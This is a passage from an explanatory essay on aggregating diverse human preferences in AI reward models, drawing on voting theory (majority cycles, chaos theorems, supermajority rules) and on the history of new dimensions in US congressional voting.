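Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the failure to how the loss limits the weights. When raters disagree, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident predictions that some raters contradict. The fit puts its limited weight on directions in which comparisons are common or the responses are far apart, so a small difference that all raters agree on can be outweighed. They prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural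 networks whose size and parameters are bounded. They also show that linear rewards respect unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the responses in each pair are equally far apart. Real data aren't this uniform, but developers could make them more so by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

The theorem shows what can happen but not how often it does. Halpern and colleagues note that the linear model is a convenient special case, since developers often train the embedding as well as the last layer, and that perfect unanimity is rare. Low-rank reward models have an advantage here because a developer can fit each rater's reward separately and then average them. A response that all the fitted rewards prefer then always has the higher average. In the example, the averaged weights are 0.2 on detail and 0.6 on warmth, and S correctly scores above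 R. This works only if the individual weights are accurate, which requires several comparisons per person.

### What one comparison per rater leaves out

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out exactly what a developer can learn from one comparison per rater and what a second comparison adds. With only one comparison each, the developer cannot tell whether raters are indifferent or evenly split. They assume that each rater's reward is linear in the response's components, that all raters' weight vectors have the same length, and that raters always choose the response with the higher reward. They also assume that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any direction, and that raters' weights are spread smoothly rather than concentrated at a few exact values.

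Under these conditions, one comparison from each of many raters identifies the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average reward, but not how widely the weights vary. Two comparisons per rater identify the entire distribution of weights, as does a single graded comparison, in which raters respond only if they strongly prefer one of the responses.

The second comparison can distinguish populations that look the same when each rater answers only one question. Suppose half the raters in one population want formal, long responses and half want informal, short ones, while tastes in another population are spread evenly in every direction. Any single question about formality or length splits both populations 50–50. But if each person answers one question about formality and another about length, everyone who picks formal also picks long in the first population, and only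 half do in the second. A developer who wants to avoid responses that some people hate needs this information, because the average reward is 2 both when a response gives everyone 2 and when it gives half of them 3 and the other half 1.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether recorded disagreement comes from lasting differences between people or from indifference that a forced choice hides. Letting raters say they have no preference would help separate the two.

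Ge and colleagues show that one comparison identifies the average when all weights have the same length, an assumption that fixes how strongly each person cares. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead let intensity vary, so that a person may value the best response at 1 or see almost no difference between any of the responses. They prove that one comparison per user can then be too little to find the response with the highest average utility. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about intensity.

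They measure the cost with a ratio called distortion, which is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 and a sharpness η, where a larger η means more reliable choices. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

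Users choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73% of the time when η is 1, and more than 99% of the time when η is 5. The bound rises from 1.08 to 2.5. The problem is worse when people choose reliably because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Collecting more comparisons from each user doesn't lower the bound for standard RLHF.

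Without a penalty for moving away from the original language model, the distortion of Bradley–Terry training grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in η. Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion can grow exponentially when there is a limit on how far the model can move. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this growth comes from a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those that the original model tends to produce. If the two distributions match, RLHF with clipped rewards is as good as any method up to a constant factor. Their reply weakens the case against RLHF as a way to maximize average utility, but doesn't address how that utility is shared out.

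### Other voting rules as loss functions

A developer can keep a single score but change the rule that produces it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions based on two classical voting rules. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head majority votes a response wins, and Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Both pick A in the example. The soft version of Copeland's rule gives little credit for widening an already large gap between two scores, so a unanimous win over C counts for little more than a narrow win over B.

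The soft Copeland loss includes a penalty on large gaps between scores, and the result depends on its strength. In the example, a weak penalty puts A first, but a strong penalty keeps the gaps so small that the loss is almost linear, and B wins again. The consistency theorem for this loss covers one pair at a time, and the Bradley–Terry loss also gives the majority's choice a higher score when it is fitted to a single pair. A drawback of majority rule is that a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. Some developers apply majority rule without a new loss function, by reducing each pair to its majority label before training.

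Majority rules don't fix the problem with linear rewards either. Ge and colleagues (2024) prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate unanimity. Their alternative, "leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality", satisfies unanimity and follows the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce that ranking. But it builds the ranking by solving a series of linear programs, which is harder to combine with ordinary training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that reduces violations of both requirements compared with a linear Bradley–Terry model, without eliminating them.

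### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each response a probability instead of a score. The probabilities are set so that if a random rater compares a response drawn from this lottery with one drawn from any other, the rater will choose the first at least half the time. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, it gets a probability of 1. If majorities form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several responses. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

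In the example, the lottery always produces A, with or without C. Exact copies don't affect it, though near-copies can. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, even when the language model must stay close to its original behaviour.

But a lottery can still give one response all of the probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if slightly more than half of raters prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and NLHF, without regularization, always produce that response. A tiny change in the population can make them always produce the other one.

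Drawing a rater at random and using that person's favourite would be proportional, producing A 60% of the time and B 40%. Kim and colleagues show that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to apply this rule. In one population, half the people might rank three responses A, B, C and half C, B, A. In another, half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the range of shares of favourites consistent with the comparisons, and give each group's favourite a probability related to that range. A spatial model with rater identifiers could avoid this problem because it estimates each person's favourite directly.

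### Small sets of rewards

A developer can also train several reward models that together reproduce the raters' disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted set of rewards as pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the rewards that favour one response equals the share of people who favour it. In the example, two rewards are enough. One ranks the responses A, B, C, with weight 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with weight 0.4.

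This method needs several people's judgments of the same pair, but not their identities. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. The number of rewards needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error, so halving the typical error requires about four times as many rewards. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing rewards that disagree sharply with most people worsens calibration only slightly. In their experiments, a training procedure that adds one reward at a time had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward.

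The models in such a set may not correspond to real groups. The two populations in the previous example would produce the same comparison data, so a set calibrated to one fits the other equally well. The developer also has to train and store several models and decide how to use them. The system could show answers from all of them, let the user pick one, or choose one at random according to the weights.

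### Rewards for groups and individuals

A system with information about its users can give different people different answers. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and the other half get the reverse. Choosing between A and B with the same probabilities for every user gives an average utility of 0.5, whatever those probabilities are. If the choice can depend on the user's type, the average can reach 1.

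Training a separate model for each group is awkward because groups usually overlap, and a user who belongs to several still receives only one answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that accounts for all of a user's group memberships. They prove that every group on a list fixed in advance gets the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

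They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, the best single lottery for that group would have given 28% more average utility than NLHF, but only 8% more than the new method. The benefit depends on choosing groups that are informative about people's preferences. Brodkey and colleagues show that the worst-case guarantee cannot improve if group membership is unrelated to what people want.

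Giving each person their own reward goes further, and a low-rank model makes this feasible. But the previous section showed little evidence that individual terms improve predictions for real raters. Halpern and colleagues also note in their survey that personalization can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already think. In their work on calibrated rewards, they give this as a reason to keep the set of rewards small.

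### The case for and against a single compromise

A single reward is easier to train and inspect, and it doesn't require identifying the user. Shirali and colleagues suggest it may also be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If raters mostly agree, separate rewards add complexity for little benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users have diverse preferences. A rule that favours broadly acceptable answers can also protect a minority from responses it strongly dislikes.

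The case against a single reward is strongest when raters really disagree and the compromise is poor. In the example, a system that always writes A never gives two of the five raters what they want, even though doing so would not make the other three worse off. Always writing B gives the majority its second choice. Neither loss would show up in a measure of how well a single reward fits the pooled comparisons.

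Much of voting theory deals with decisions that bind everybody, such as laws. How a chatbot replies to someone about grief, or how long it makes a summary, mainly affects the person who asked, so there is little reason to make everyone accept the median or mean position. Whether it refuses to help with something dangerous affects other people, so a common rule is easier to justify. For such shared decisions, the mean is better if there are good estimates of how strongly people care, because it lets a minority with a great deal at stake outweigh a nearly indifferent majority. The median is safer if those estimates are unreliable.

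## What does a second dimension do to a collective choice?

On a single axis, the median rater's favourite response wins a majority vote. With two axes, every possible response usually loses to some other response, so the winner can depend on which responses people compare and in what order. Aldrich and colleagues stress that the one-dimensional result is fragile, because even a tiny departure from a single line leaves no median voter. But a tiny departure has only small consequences, and some ways of combining preferences avoid the problem altogether.

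### A cycle among three responses

Suppose raters care about how detailed a response is (the first coordinate) and how warm it is (the second). They form three groups of equal size and compare three responses: X at (1, 0), Y at (3.5, 0.75) and Z at (1.5, 2.25). Everyone chooses the nearer response. The table gives each group's squared distance from each response, how the group would rank the responses if only detail mattered, and how it ranks them when both qualities matter.

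| Group | Ideal point | X | Y | Z | Detail only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 12.8 | 7.3 | X, Z, Y | X, Z, Y |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 9.0 | 0.8 | 11.3 | Y, Z, X | Y, X, Z |
| 3 | (2, 3) | 10.0 | 7.3 | 0.8 | Z, X, Y | Z, Y, X |

If only detail mattered, Group 3 would hold the median position, and Z would be the response closest to that position. Z would beat X with the votes of Groups 2 and 3, and would beat Y with the votes of Groups 1 and 3. It would also have the highest Borda score, at 0.67, compared with 0.5 for X and 0.33 for Y.

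Warmth changes two of these choices. Group 2 now prefers X to Z, because Z is far too warm for it, and Group 3 now prefers Y to X, because X is too cold. As a result, X beats Z, Z beats Y and Y beats X, each by two groups to one. Every group still has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle because a different pair of groups makes up the majority each time. Each response wins two-thirds of the choices against one rival and one-third against the other, so all three Borda scores are 0.5.

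If the groups vote on two responses and then vote between the winner and the third, the third response always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting picks the result. If they start with X and Y, Y wins and then loses to Z. If they start with Y and Z, Z wins and then loses to X.

### Plott's condition

No other response would settle the matter for these groups, because every point in the plane loses to some other point. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when an unbeaten point exists. It must be possible to pair off all the voters whose ideal point differs from the proposed outcome, so that the two members of each pair want to move the outcome in exactly opposite directions. When preferences depend on distance, the outcome must lie on the straight line between the two members' ideal points.

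If we treat each group as one voter, the example meets this condition only if the three ideal points lie on a line. If Group 3 were at (2, 0), its ideal point would be unbeaten, because no move away from it would please both Group 1 and Group 2. If Group 3 were at (2, 0.1), Groups 1 and 2 would both prefer a slightly colder response to Group 3's favourite and could outvote Group 3.

*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) sets out Plott's assumptions that utility functions are smooth, the number of voters is finite, and at most one voter's ideal point is at the proposed outcome. The last assumption matters because, if two of five voters share an ideal point and the other three surround it, that point is unbeaten even though the three do not balance one another. Any move away from the shared point pleases at most two of the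 surrounding voters, so the pair and at least one other voter form a majority against it.

A larger population does not make the condition easier to meet. McKelvey and colleagues extend the theorem to a continuous spread of voters and conclude that an equilibrium would be rare here too. Any wedge drawn outwards from the unbeaten point must contain the same share of voters' ideal points as the opposite wedge. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that other proposed conditions for avoiding cycles also fail in several dimensions when tastes differ even modestly.

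### From anywhere to anywhere

The McKelvey–Schofield theorems, often called the chaos theorems, show that when there is no unbeaten point, cycles generally extend beyond a small area near the middle. Richard McKelvey proved the first version in 1976 for preferences based on distance, and Norman Schofield proved a related result in 1978. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) requires only that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, a sequence of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that everyone likes less than the starting point.

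Among the three groups, for example, a majority prefers Y to X, and a majority prefers Z to Y. Someone then proposes W, at (1.5, −2), a response so cold that it is outside the triangle formed by the three ideal points. W beats Z because it is slightly closer to the ideal points of Groups 1 and 2. Three majority votes have now led from X to a response that all three groups like less than X.

The theorem proves that such a path exists, but doesn't predict that a real group will follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what someone would need to exploit it. This person must control the agenda, know everybody's preferences, and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however extreme. The voters must act on even the smallest differences and judge each pair of proposals without thinking about later votes.

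Voters who look ahead can change the result. Suppose the three groups know they will vote on X against Y, then on the winner against Z. Group 2 likes Y best and Z least, but can see that Y would lose to Z. It does better by voting for X, which then beats Z. The order of voting also limits which policies can win. Under ordinary parliamentary rules, the existing policy enters the final vote. If that policy is X, W cannot replace it, because W would lose to X in that vote.

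### How far from the centre can majorities go?

Feld and colleagues measure the scope for manipulation with a circle called the yolk. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If an unbeaten point exists, all median lines pass through it and the yolk has a radius of zero. Otherwise, the radius r measures how far the population is from having one. A point loses to any alternative that is more than 2r closer to the centre of the yolk. Each vote can therefore move the outcome at most 2r farther from the centre, and k votes can move it at most 2kr.

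For three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. In the example its radius is 1.07, which is large compared with the distances between responses, so a cycle among X, Y and Z is unsurprising. If Group 3 were at (2, 0.1) instead, the radius would be 0.05. Every response could still be beaten by another, but moving the outcome two units further from the centre would take a series of at least 20 votes.

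The damage from a second dimension therefore grows gradually as people disagree more along it, even though the median result fails at once. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, which would keep most majority decisions near the centre. They also show that banning large changes makes it much harder to move outcomes outward. With a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of six units per proposal, one vote can move an outcome from 2 units from the centre to 4, but from 30 units only to about 30.2.

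The uncovered set, which Nicholas Miller proposed in 1980, is another way to define the central area. Option A covers option B if A beats B and everything that B beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. An uncovered option beats every other option either directly or by beating a third option that does. If only X, Y and Z are available, all three are uncovered. If W is added, X covers it, because X beats both W and Z, the only option W beats. A voter who looks ahead would have little reason to propose W.

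### What committees do

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) reported the classic series of laboratory experiments on whether majority decisions stay near the centre. When an unbeaten point existed, it predicted the committees' decisions better than any of the other theories the paper considered. Even without such a point, the decisions were less scattered than one might expect from the chaos theorems.

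*The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) describes a later analysis of this work, which found that 12 of the 15 committees in one of Fiorina and Plott's series had chosen a point inside the uncovered set. Bianco and his collaborators also ran 103 sessions of their own, in which participants earned more money the closer the committee's decision was to their assigned ideal point. Across all the sessions, 65 decisions fell inside the uncovered set and another 13 just outside it.

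These totals combine settings with very different results. In one five-member arrangement, all 28 decisions fell inside the uncovered set, but the set made up 64% of the area where no change could please everybody, so this was not a demanding test. In the other, the set made up only 18% of that area and still contained 17 of 28 decisions, which is much better evidence. With 35 members and little or no communication, fewer than half of the decisions fell inside the set.

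Another explanation for these results is that people choose fair outcomes. The centre of the space usually gives members similar payoffs, so fairness and the uncovered set often predict the same decisions. Sauermann's *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* separated the two explanations in an experiment with five-member committees by changing which points gave equal payoffs while keeping the uncovered set the same. The uncovered set contained 94% of decisions when the fair points were inside it, but only 4% when they were outside. This is strong evidence that concern for fairness, rather than the strategic reasoning behind the uncovered set, produced the stability in these committees.

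Stability may also weaken when committees decide repeatedly. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees made several decisions under two of Fiorina and Plott's preference arrangements. When there was an unbeaten point, their decisions gradually moved away from it.

Evidence from legislatures is less controlled. Bianco and colleagues describe the US Senate's 1974 debate on federal school funding, in which senators disagreed about both the scope of the funding and busing to integrate schools. The original bill was very liberal on both. A series of amendments moved it into the Senate's estimated uncovered set, which was more conservative on race. The outcome was outside the uncovered set of the Democratic majority, so the Democrats could not dictate the result even though they controlled the chamber.

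These findings don't transfer easily to reward models. Committee members can talk, notice that an outcome is unfair, and change a proposal before voting on it, whereas raters judge fixed pairs of responses separately. Raters might still prefer responses that would suit other people, but they are usually asked only which response is better.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group can also prevent cycles by making it harder to replace an option. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, calculates how large a majority the rule must require. Suppose that n people choose from a closed, bounded region of m dimensions with no holes or dents, and that their preferences are continuous and convex. An option that no group of d people would replace is certain to exist, whatever the preferences, exactly when

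d > (m / (m + 1)) × n

For 100 people, this means 51 votes in one dimension, 67 in two, 76 in three and 91 in ten. Similarly, for a finite list of T options, d must be greater than ((T − 1) / T) × n. In the example, both formulas require more than two-thirds support, but each step in the cycle has exactly two-thirds.

A supermajority rule is stable because it favours whatever response is already in place. If replacing a response takes more than two-thirds of the raters, none of X, Y and Z can replace another, but the rule doesn't determine which of them to choose initially. With many dimensions, stability requires a majority so large that the rule comes close to giving every small minority a veto.

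Greenberg's bound covers the worst case. Caplin and Nalebuff show that a 64% majority is enough in any number of dimensions if people's characteristics are suitably distributed. No alternative can then win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's preferred option. The result applies when preferences depend on distance, or more generally when utility is linear in those characteristics. The distribution is suitable if the density of ideal points is log-concave, which means that its logarithm never curves upwards. Bell curves and uniform distributions over a disc qualify, but a population split into separate camps does not.

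Everyone who prefers a rival to the mean lies on one side of a cutting line, and the mean lies on the other. If the population is log-concave, the side without the mean contains at most 1 − 1/e of the people, so at most about 63.2% can prefer the rival.

The three groups violate this condition because all the raters are concentrated at three points. Their mean is (2, 1), but Groups 1 and 2 both prefer (2, 0), which therefore beats the mean with two-thirds of the vote. The mean can also lose in a population split into two tight camps, because a camp with 70% of the people can defeat it alone. The international survey by Zhang and colleagues is more encouraging for AI raters because it found no separate camps.

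Coggins and Perali (1998) point out in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* that the Venetian procedure for electing a doge, dating from 1268, required a supermajority that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula for the 64% rule.

### Taking one issue at a time

Legislatures often prevent cycles by limiting what members can propose. Bianco and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Shepsle and others on how committees and rules about relevance can divide a complex question into votes on single issues. Each vote then has a median. In the example, the median amount of detail is 2 and the median warmth is 0, so separate votes produce a response at (2, 0). Groups 1 and 3 both prefer (1.5, 0.8), but they can't reach it if each proposal may change only one quality.

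For a reward model, this solution depends on the choice of axes. Preference data usually leave the axes free to rotate, as with NOMINATE's map, whereas legislatures at least have rules that define what counts as a separate issue. If a developer rotated the axes by 45 degrees and took the median along each new one, the result would be (2, 2), a much warmer response, even though the raters' ideal points had not changed. The mean stays at (2, 1) however the axes are rotated.

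Majority votes on separate issues can also leave most voters on the losing side of most issues. Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) gives an example in which five voters decide three yes-or-no issues. Two voters win on all three, while each of the others wins on one and loses on two. With other preferences, there may be no voter who agrees with the winning side on every issue. A developer who asks raters separately about length, tone and caution, and follows the majority on each, could therefore produce a combination that few of them wanted.

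Cross-cutting disagreements make such results more likely. Miller calculates that if two issues each divide voters almost evenly, and opinions on them are unrelated, the people who win on both may be little more than a quarter of the total. Such disagreements can also make majority rule easier to accept, because people who lose on one issue often win on another.

### What a single reward does with a cycle

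Cycles affect only rules that depend on which response wins each majority vote. Averaging the raters' rewards avoids them because it gives every response a number, and numbers can always be ranked. In the example, Z has the lowest average squared distance (6.5, against 6.7 for X and 7.0 for Y), so it wins even though two groups prefer X to Z. Using a randomly drawn rater's favourite also avoids cycles, and produces each response a third of the time. A maximal lottery gives the same probabilities here. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules, which depend on majorities, leave X, Y and Z tied. Giving each group its own reward makes a collective choice unnecessary.

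An ordinary reward model assigns each response a score, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If X scores above Z and Z scores above Y, then X must score above Y, but two-thirds of the raters prefer Y to X. When all pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, which are equal here, so it gives all three the same reward. It then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, as it would if the raters had no preferences, when the real split is 67–33.

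Small details, such as how often each pair is compared, can break this tie. Suppose the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of X with Z as of either other pair. The fitted rewards become about 0.13 for X, 0 for Y and −0.13 for Z. With β = 10 and a language model that initially produced the three responses equally often, training makes it write X about 75% of the time and Z 5%. Doubling the comparisons of Z with Y instead would put Z first, and doubling those of Y with X would put Y first. In each case the rewards would look like an ordinary ranking, with no sign that the frequency of the pairs had decided the order.

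Noise in the raters' choices also breaks the tie, but less arbitrarily. If raters choose with the logistic probabilities that PAL uses, the Borda scores are about 0.51 for Z, 0.50 for X and 0.49 for Y. Z leads and also has the highest average reward, although the majorities still form a cycle.

The reward model's top choice also depends on which responses are sampled. If the language model had also produced a response at the mean, (2, 1), it would have beaten X, Y and Z by two groups to one each time, and the reward model would have ranked it first. Suppose the sample also included a response at (2, 0), which beats the one at the mean but loses to Y. The responses at (2, 1) and (2, 0) would then tie for first and form a new cycle with Y.

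## How have new dimensions appeared in politics?

Over two centuries, several disagreements have cut across the main axis of American politics. Some formed a lasting second axis. Others lined up with the main axis (absorption), broke up the party system, or slowly changed what the main axis meant. One issue can do several of these things in turn. Slavery formed a second axis in Congress in the 1830s, helped destroy the Whig party in the early 1850s, and then became the main axis.

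### Civil rights as a second axis

Poole and Rosenthal looked for second axes by sorting House votes from 1789 to 1985 into six subjects. They counted the second axis as important for a subject in a particular House if that House held at least ten votes on the subject, the two axes together achieved a proportional reduction in error (PRE) of at least 0.5, and the second axis contributed at least 0.1 of that.

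From 1851 to 1938, the second axis met this standard only three times, each time on a single subject. From 1939 to 1970, it met the standard in every House except the 1947–48 House, which held too few votes on civil liberties to qualify. It met the standard only once more before the data end in 1985.

The second axis affected votes well beyond civil rights. In all but one of the Houses that met the standard between 1939 and 1970, it was important for at least two subjects, such as social welfare, farming or foreign policy. *The Spatial Mapping of Minimum Wage Legislation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1991) examined all 71 House votes on the minimum wage between 1937 and 1985 and found that they depended on both axes. Southern Democrats often voted with the Republicans on wages, so a model without the second axis would have predicted votes less accurately, even on an old economic issue.

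Poole and Rosenthal also measured the fit separately for votes on slavery and on black Americans' civil rights. The table shows some of their results for the House.

| Years | Subject | Votes on it | PRE, one axis | PRE, two axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1837–38 | Slavery | 39 of 475 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1843–44 | Slavery | 44 of 597 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 1847–48 | Slavery | 29 of 478 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
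| 1851–52 | Slavery | 14 of 455 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1853–54 | Slavery | 159 of 607 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 1921–22 | Civil rights | 14 of 362 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1941–42 | Civil rights | 8 of 152 | −0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1957–58 | Civil rights | 6 of 193 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1965–66 | Civil rights | 22 of 394 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 1977–78 | Civil rights | 6 of 1,540 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Civil rights had not always cut across the parties. In 1921–22, when the House voted on a federal law against lynching, the main axis predicted civil rights votes almost perfectly. Twenty years later, it predicted them slightly less accurately than always guessing the majority side would have.

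This failure was visible early, but only when civil rights votes were analyzed separately. In 1941–42, adding a second axis raised accuracy on those votes from 80% to 95%. Because only eight of 152 roll calls concerned civil rights, that improvement added about 0.8 percentage points to overall accuracy.

The two-axis figures also benefit from hindsight. Poole and Rosenthal estimated each member's position from a whole career, so votes from the 1950s and 1960s helped define the axis on which they placed members in 1941. An analyst in 1942 could have noticed that one axis fit these eight votes poorly, but would have had little evidence about what the missing axis was.

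The gap between northern and southern Democrats took longer to show up in their overall positions. Poole and Rosenthal ranked all pairs of Democratic senators by the distance between them and tested whether northerners and southerners were further from each other than from members of their own group. The difference was not statistically significant in 1933–34 or in 1943–44. By 1963–64 it was very large, and the Senate had in effect become a three-party chamber. The separation was still detectable in 1985–86 but much weaker.

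### How race joined the main axis

By 1977–78, the second axis added only 0.02 to the PRE for civil rights votes. Members still disagreed about race, but their positions on the main axis now predicted which side they would take.

Voteview's *Thurmond, Lott, and the Politics of Race* (2002) illustrates the change with maps of the Senate. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed by 73 votes to 27. A map with two axes misplaced only five senators, and positions on the second axis mattered a great deal to the vote. On an amendment to a hate-crimes bill about 35 years later, the line dividing yes votes from no votes was almost vertical, so the second axis hardly mattered. In the Senate of 2001–02, the first axis alone accounted for 93% of choices, and the second mattered mainly on abortion and some votes on guns.

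Both the bills and the legislators had changed. Poole and Rosenthal note that the earlier votes concerned the status of black southerners, while those of the 1970s and 1980s concerned measures with effects across the country. Southern Democrats also faced a growing number of registered black voters and gradually adopted the national party's positions. In the 1970s, those who strayed too far from the party's northern wing risked losing their seniority privileges in the House.

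Noel (2014) argues in *Political Ideologies and Political Parties in America* that modern liberalism and conservatism emerged independently of the parties and then reshaped them. If so, people who wrote and argued about politics may have linked their views on race and economics before the same link appeared in congressional roll calls.

Existing dimensions can also absorb a technical issue with no comparable moral weight. In *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1994) followed votes on railroads from 1874 until the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The earlier votes did not fit members' long-term positions, but those in the years just before the act did. The two existing axes were enough together, but neither was enough alone. On an amendment about freight prices in January 1885, the cutting line ran at an angle to both axes. The model misclassified 28 members, and a party-line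 prediction would have misclassified 24 more.

Poole and Rosenthal suggest a reason for this. Voters find it hard to judge a complicated bill, so it helps them to see that their legislator voted with the usual allies, who normally vote the right way. Breaking with those allies is worthwhile only if the local interest is strong. AI raters who judge responses privately have no such incentive to agree with one another, so absorption may be slower among them or may not happen.

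### Slavery and the collapse of the Whigs

For about a decade, slavery fitted on a second axis, much as civil rights later did. This axis separated the northern and southern wings within both the Democratic and Whig parties. As the table shows, the fit began to fail in 1847–48, when the PRE on slavery votes was below 0.5 even with two axes.

The House of 1851–52 is the clearest case of breakdown. One axis classified only 70.2% of its votes correctly, and four axes classified 78%, no better than a single axis did a century later. Correlations between members' positions, estimated separately for each House, suggest that the ordinary axis had temporarily stopped organizing votes, rather than that members had changed positions. The correlation was only 0.33 for members who served in both 1849–50 and 1851–52, but 0.88 for those who served in both 1849–50 and 1853–54.

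The number of votes on slavery was a misleading measure of its importance. The number fell from 84 in 1841–42, about 9% of all votes, to 14 in 1851–52, about 3%. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that Congress may have held fewer votes because the issue had become so hard to handle. In 1853–54, Congress passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, which opened new territories to slavery if their settlers chose it. Slavery accounted for a quarter of that House's votes, and one axis predicted them very well. Poole and Rosenthal conclude that slavery itself probably defined the main axis by then.

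Presidential elections showed the change later than roll calls did. *Critical Elections and Political Realignments in the United States 1860–2000* (2019) describes the Democrats and Whigs as roughly comparable in strength from 1836 to 1852, and neither party dominated the North or the South. By 1860, the parties' support was sectional. Abraham Lincoln, the Republican candidate, won majorities in 15 northern and western states, while two rival Democrats won most of the South. Someone who studied only presidential results could have missed the change in 1852, five years after the model's fit began to worsen.

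It is less clear why slavery broke the party system and civil rights did not. Poole and Rosenthal point out that civil rights never took up a large share of House votes, so the debate remained contained. But slavery also took up a modest share while the spatial model's fit to slavery votes was getting worse, and it became dominant only afterwards. An issue's share of the agenda is therefore a poor guide to whether a second dimension will last.

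### When the axis stays but its meaning changes

Macdonald and Rabinowitz (1987), in *The Dynamics of Structural Realignment*, propose a more gradual process in which new ideological divisions appear in congressional votes and presidential elections and reorganize politics. At any one time, Congress has essentially one line of conflict, but the issues that define it change.

Poole and Rosenthal tested this idea by fitting a separate one-axis model to each Congress, which allowed the axis to change completely every two years. They compared these models with a single axis that kept members in fixed positions throughout their careers. If the main line of conflict had changed quickly, the separate models would have fitted much better. After the Civil War, they fitted only slightly better, which supports slow change. From about 1941 to 1970, however, a model with two axes fitted clearly better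 than both. Congress then had two conflicts at once, which a single changing axis could not capture.

But an axis can change meaning even when the ordering of members along it is stable. Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski's *A House Divided?* uses standard NOMINATE scores to predict how later members would have voted on the antilynching bill of 1922. The scores imply that recent Democrats would have opposed it, including John Lewis, a leader of the civil rights movement who later represented Georgia. This absurd prediction comes from treating the axis's meaning as constant, when Democrats have always been on its left even though their party's position on race has reversed.

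Bateman and colleagues then fitted a model to civil rights votes alone. The model correctly showed Republicans as the more racially liberal party in 1877 and Democrats as the more racially liberal party today, but its estimates of how policy had moved were still wrong. Between 1957 and 2006, Congress passed a series of increasingly strong voting rights laws. A bill that strengthened the existing law should have had a cutting point further to the left, and a bill that only renewed it should have had one in the same place. Instead, the estimated cutting points moved to the right.

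The cause was growing agreement. In 2006, only 33 House members and no senators voted against renewing the Voting Rights Act. The model fitted the small number of opponents by moving the cutting point towards the conservative end of the axis. Moving almost everyone to the left would have fitted equally well, and the votes cannot distinguish the two explanations because they show only how members differ from one another. A reward model would have the same problem if all raters' standards changed together between two rounds of data collection.

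To solve this problem, Bateman and colleagues used the contents of bills to infer how members would have voted on them. For example, anyone who voted for the Voting Rights Act of 1965 would presumably have voted for the much weaker Civil Rights Act of 1957, so they added that vote to the member's record. In the 4,166 cases where a member had actually voted on several linked bills, the votes contradicted this reasoning only 358 times.

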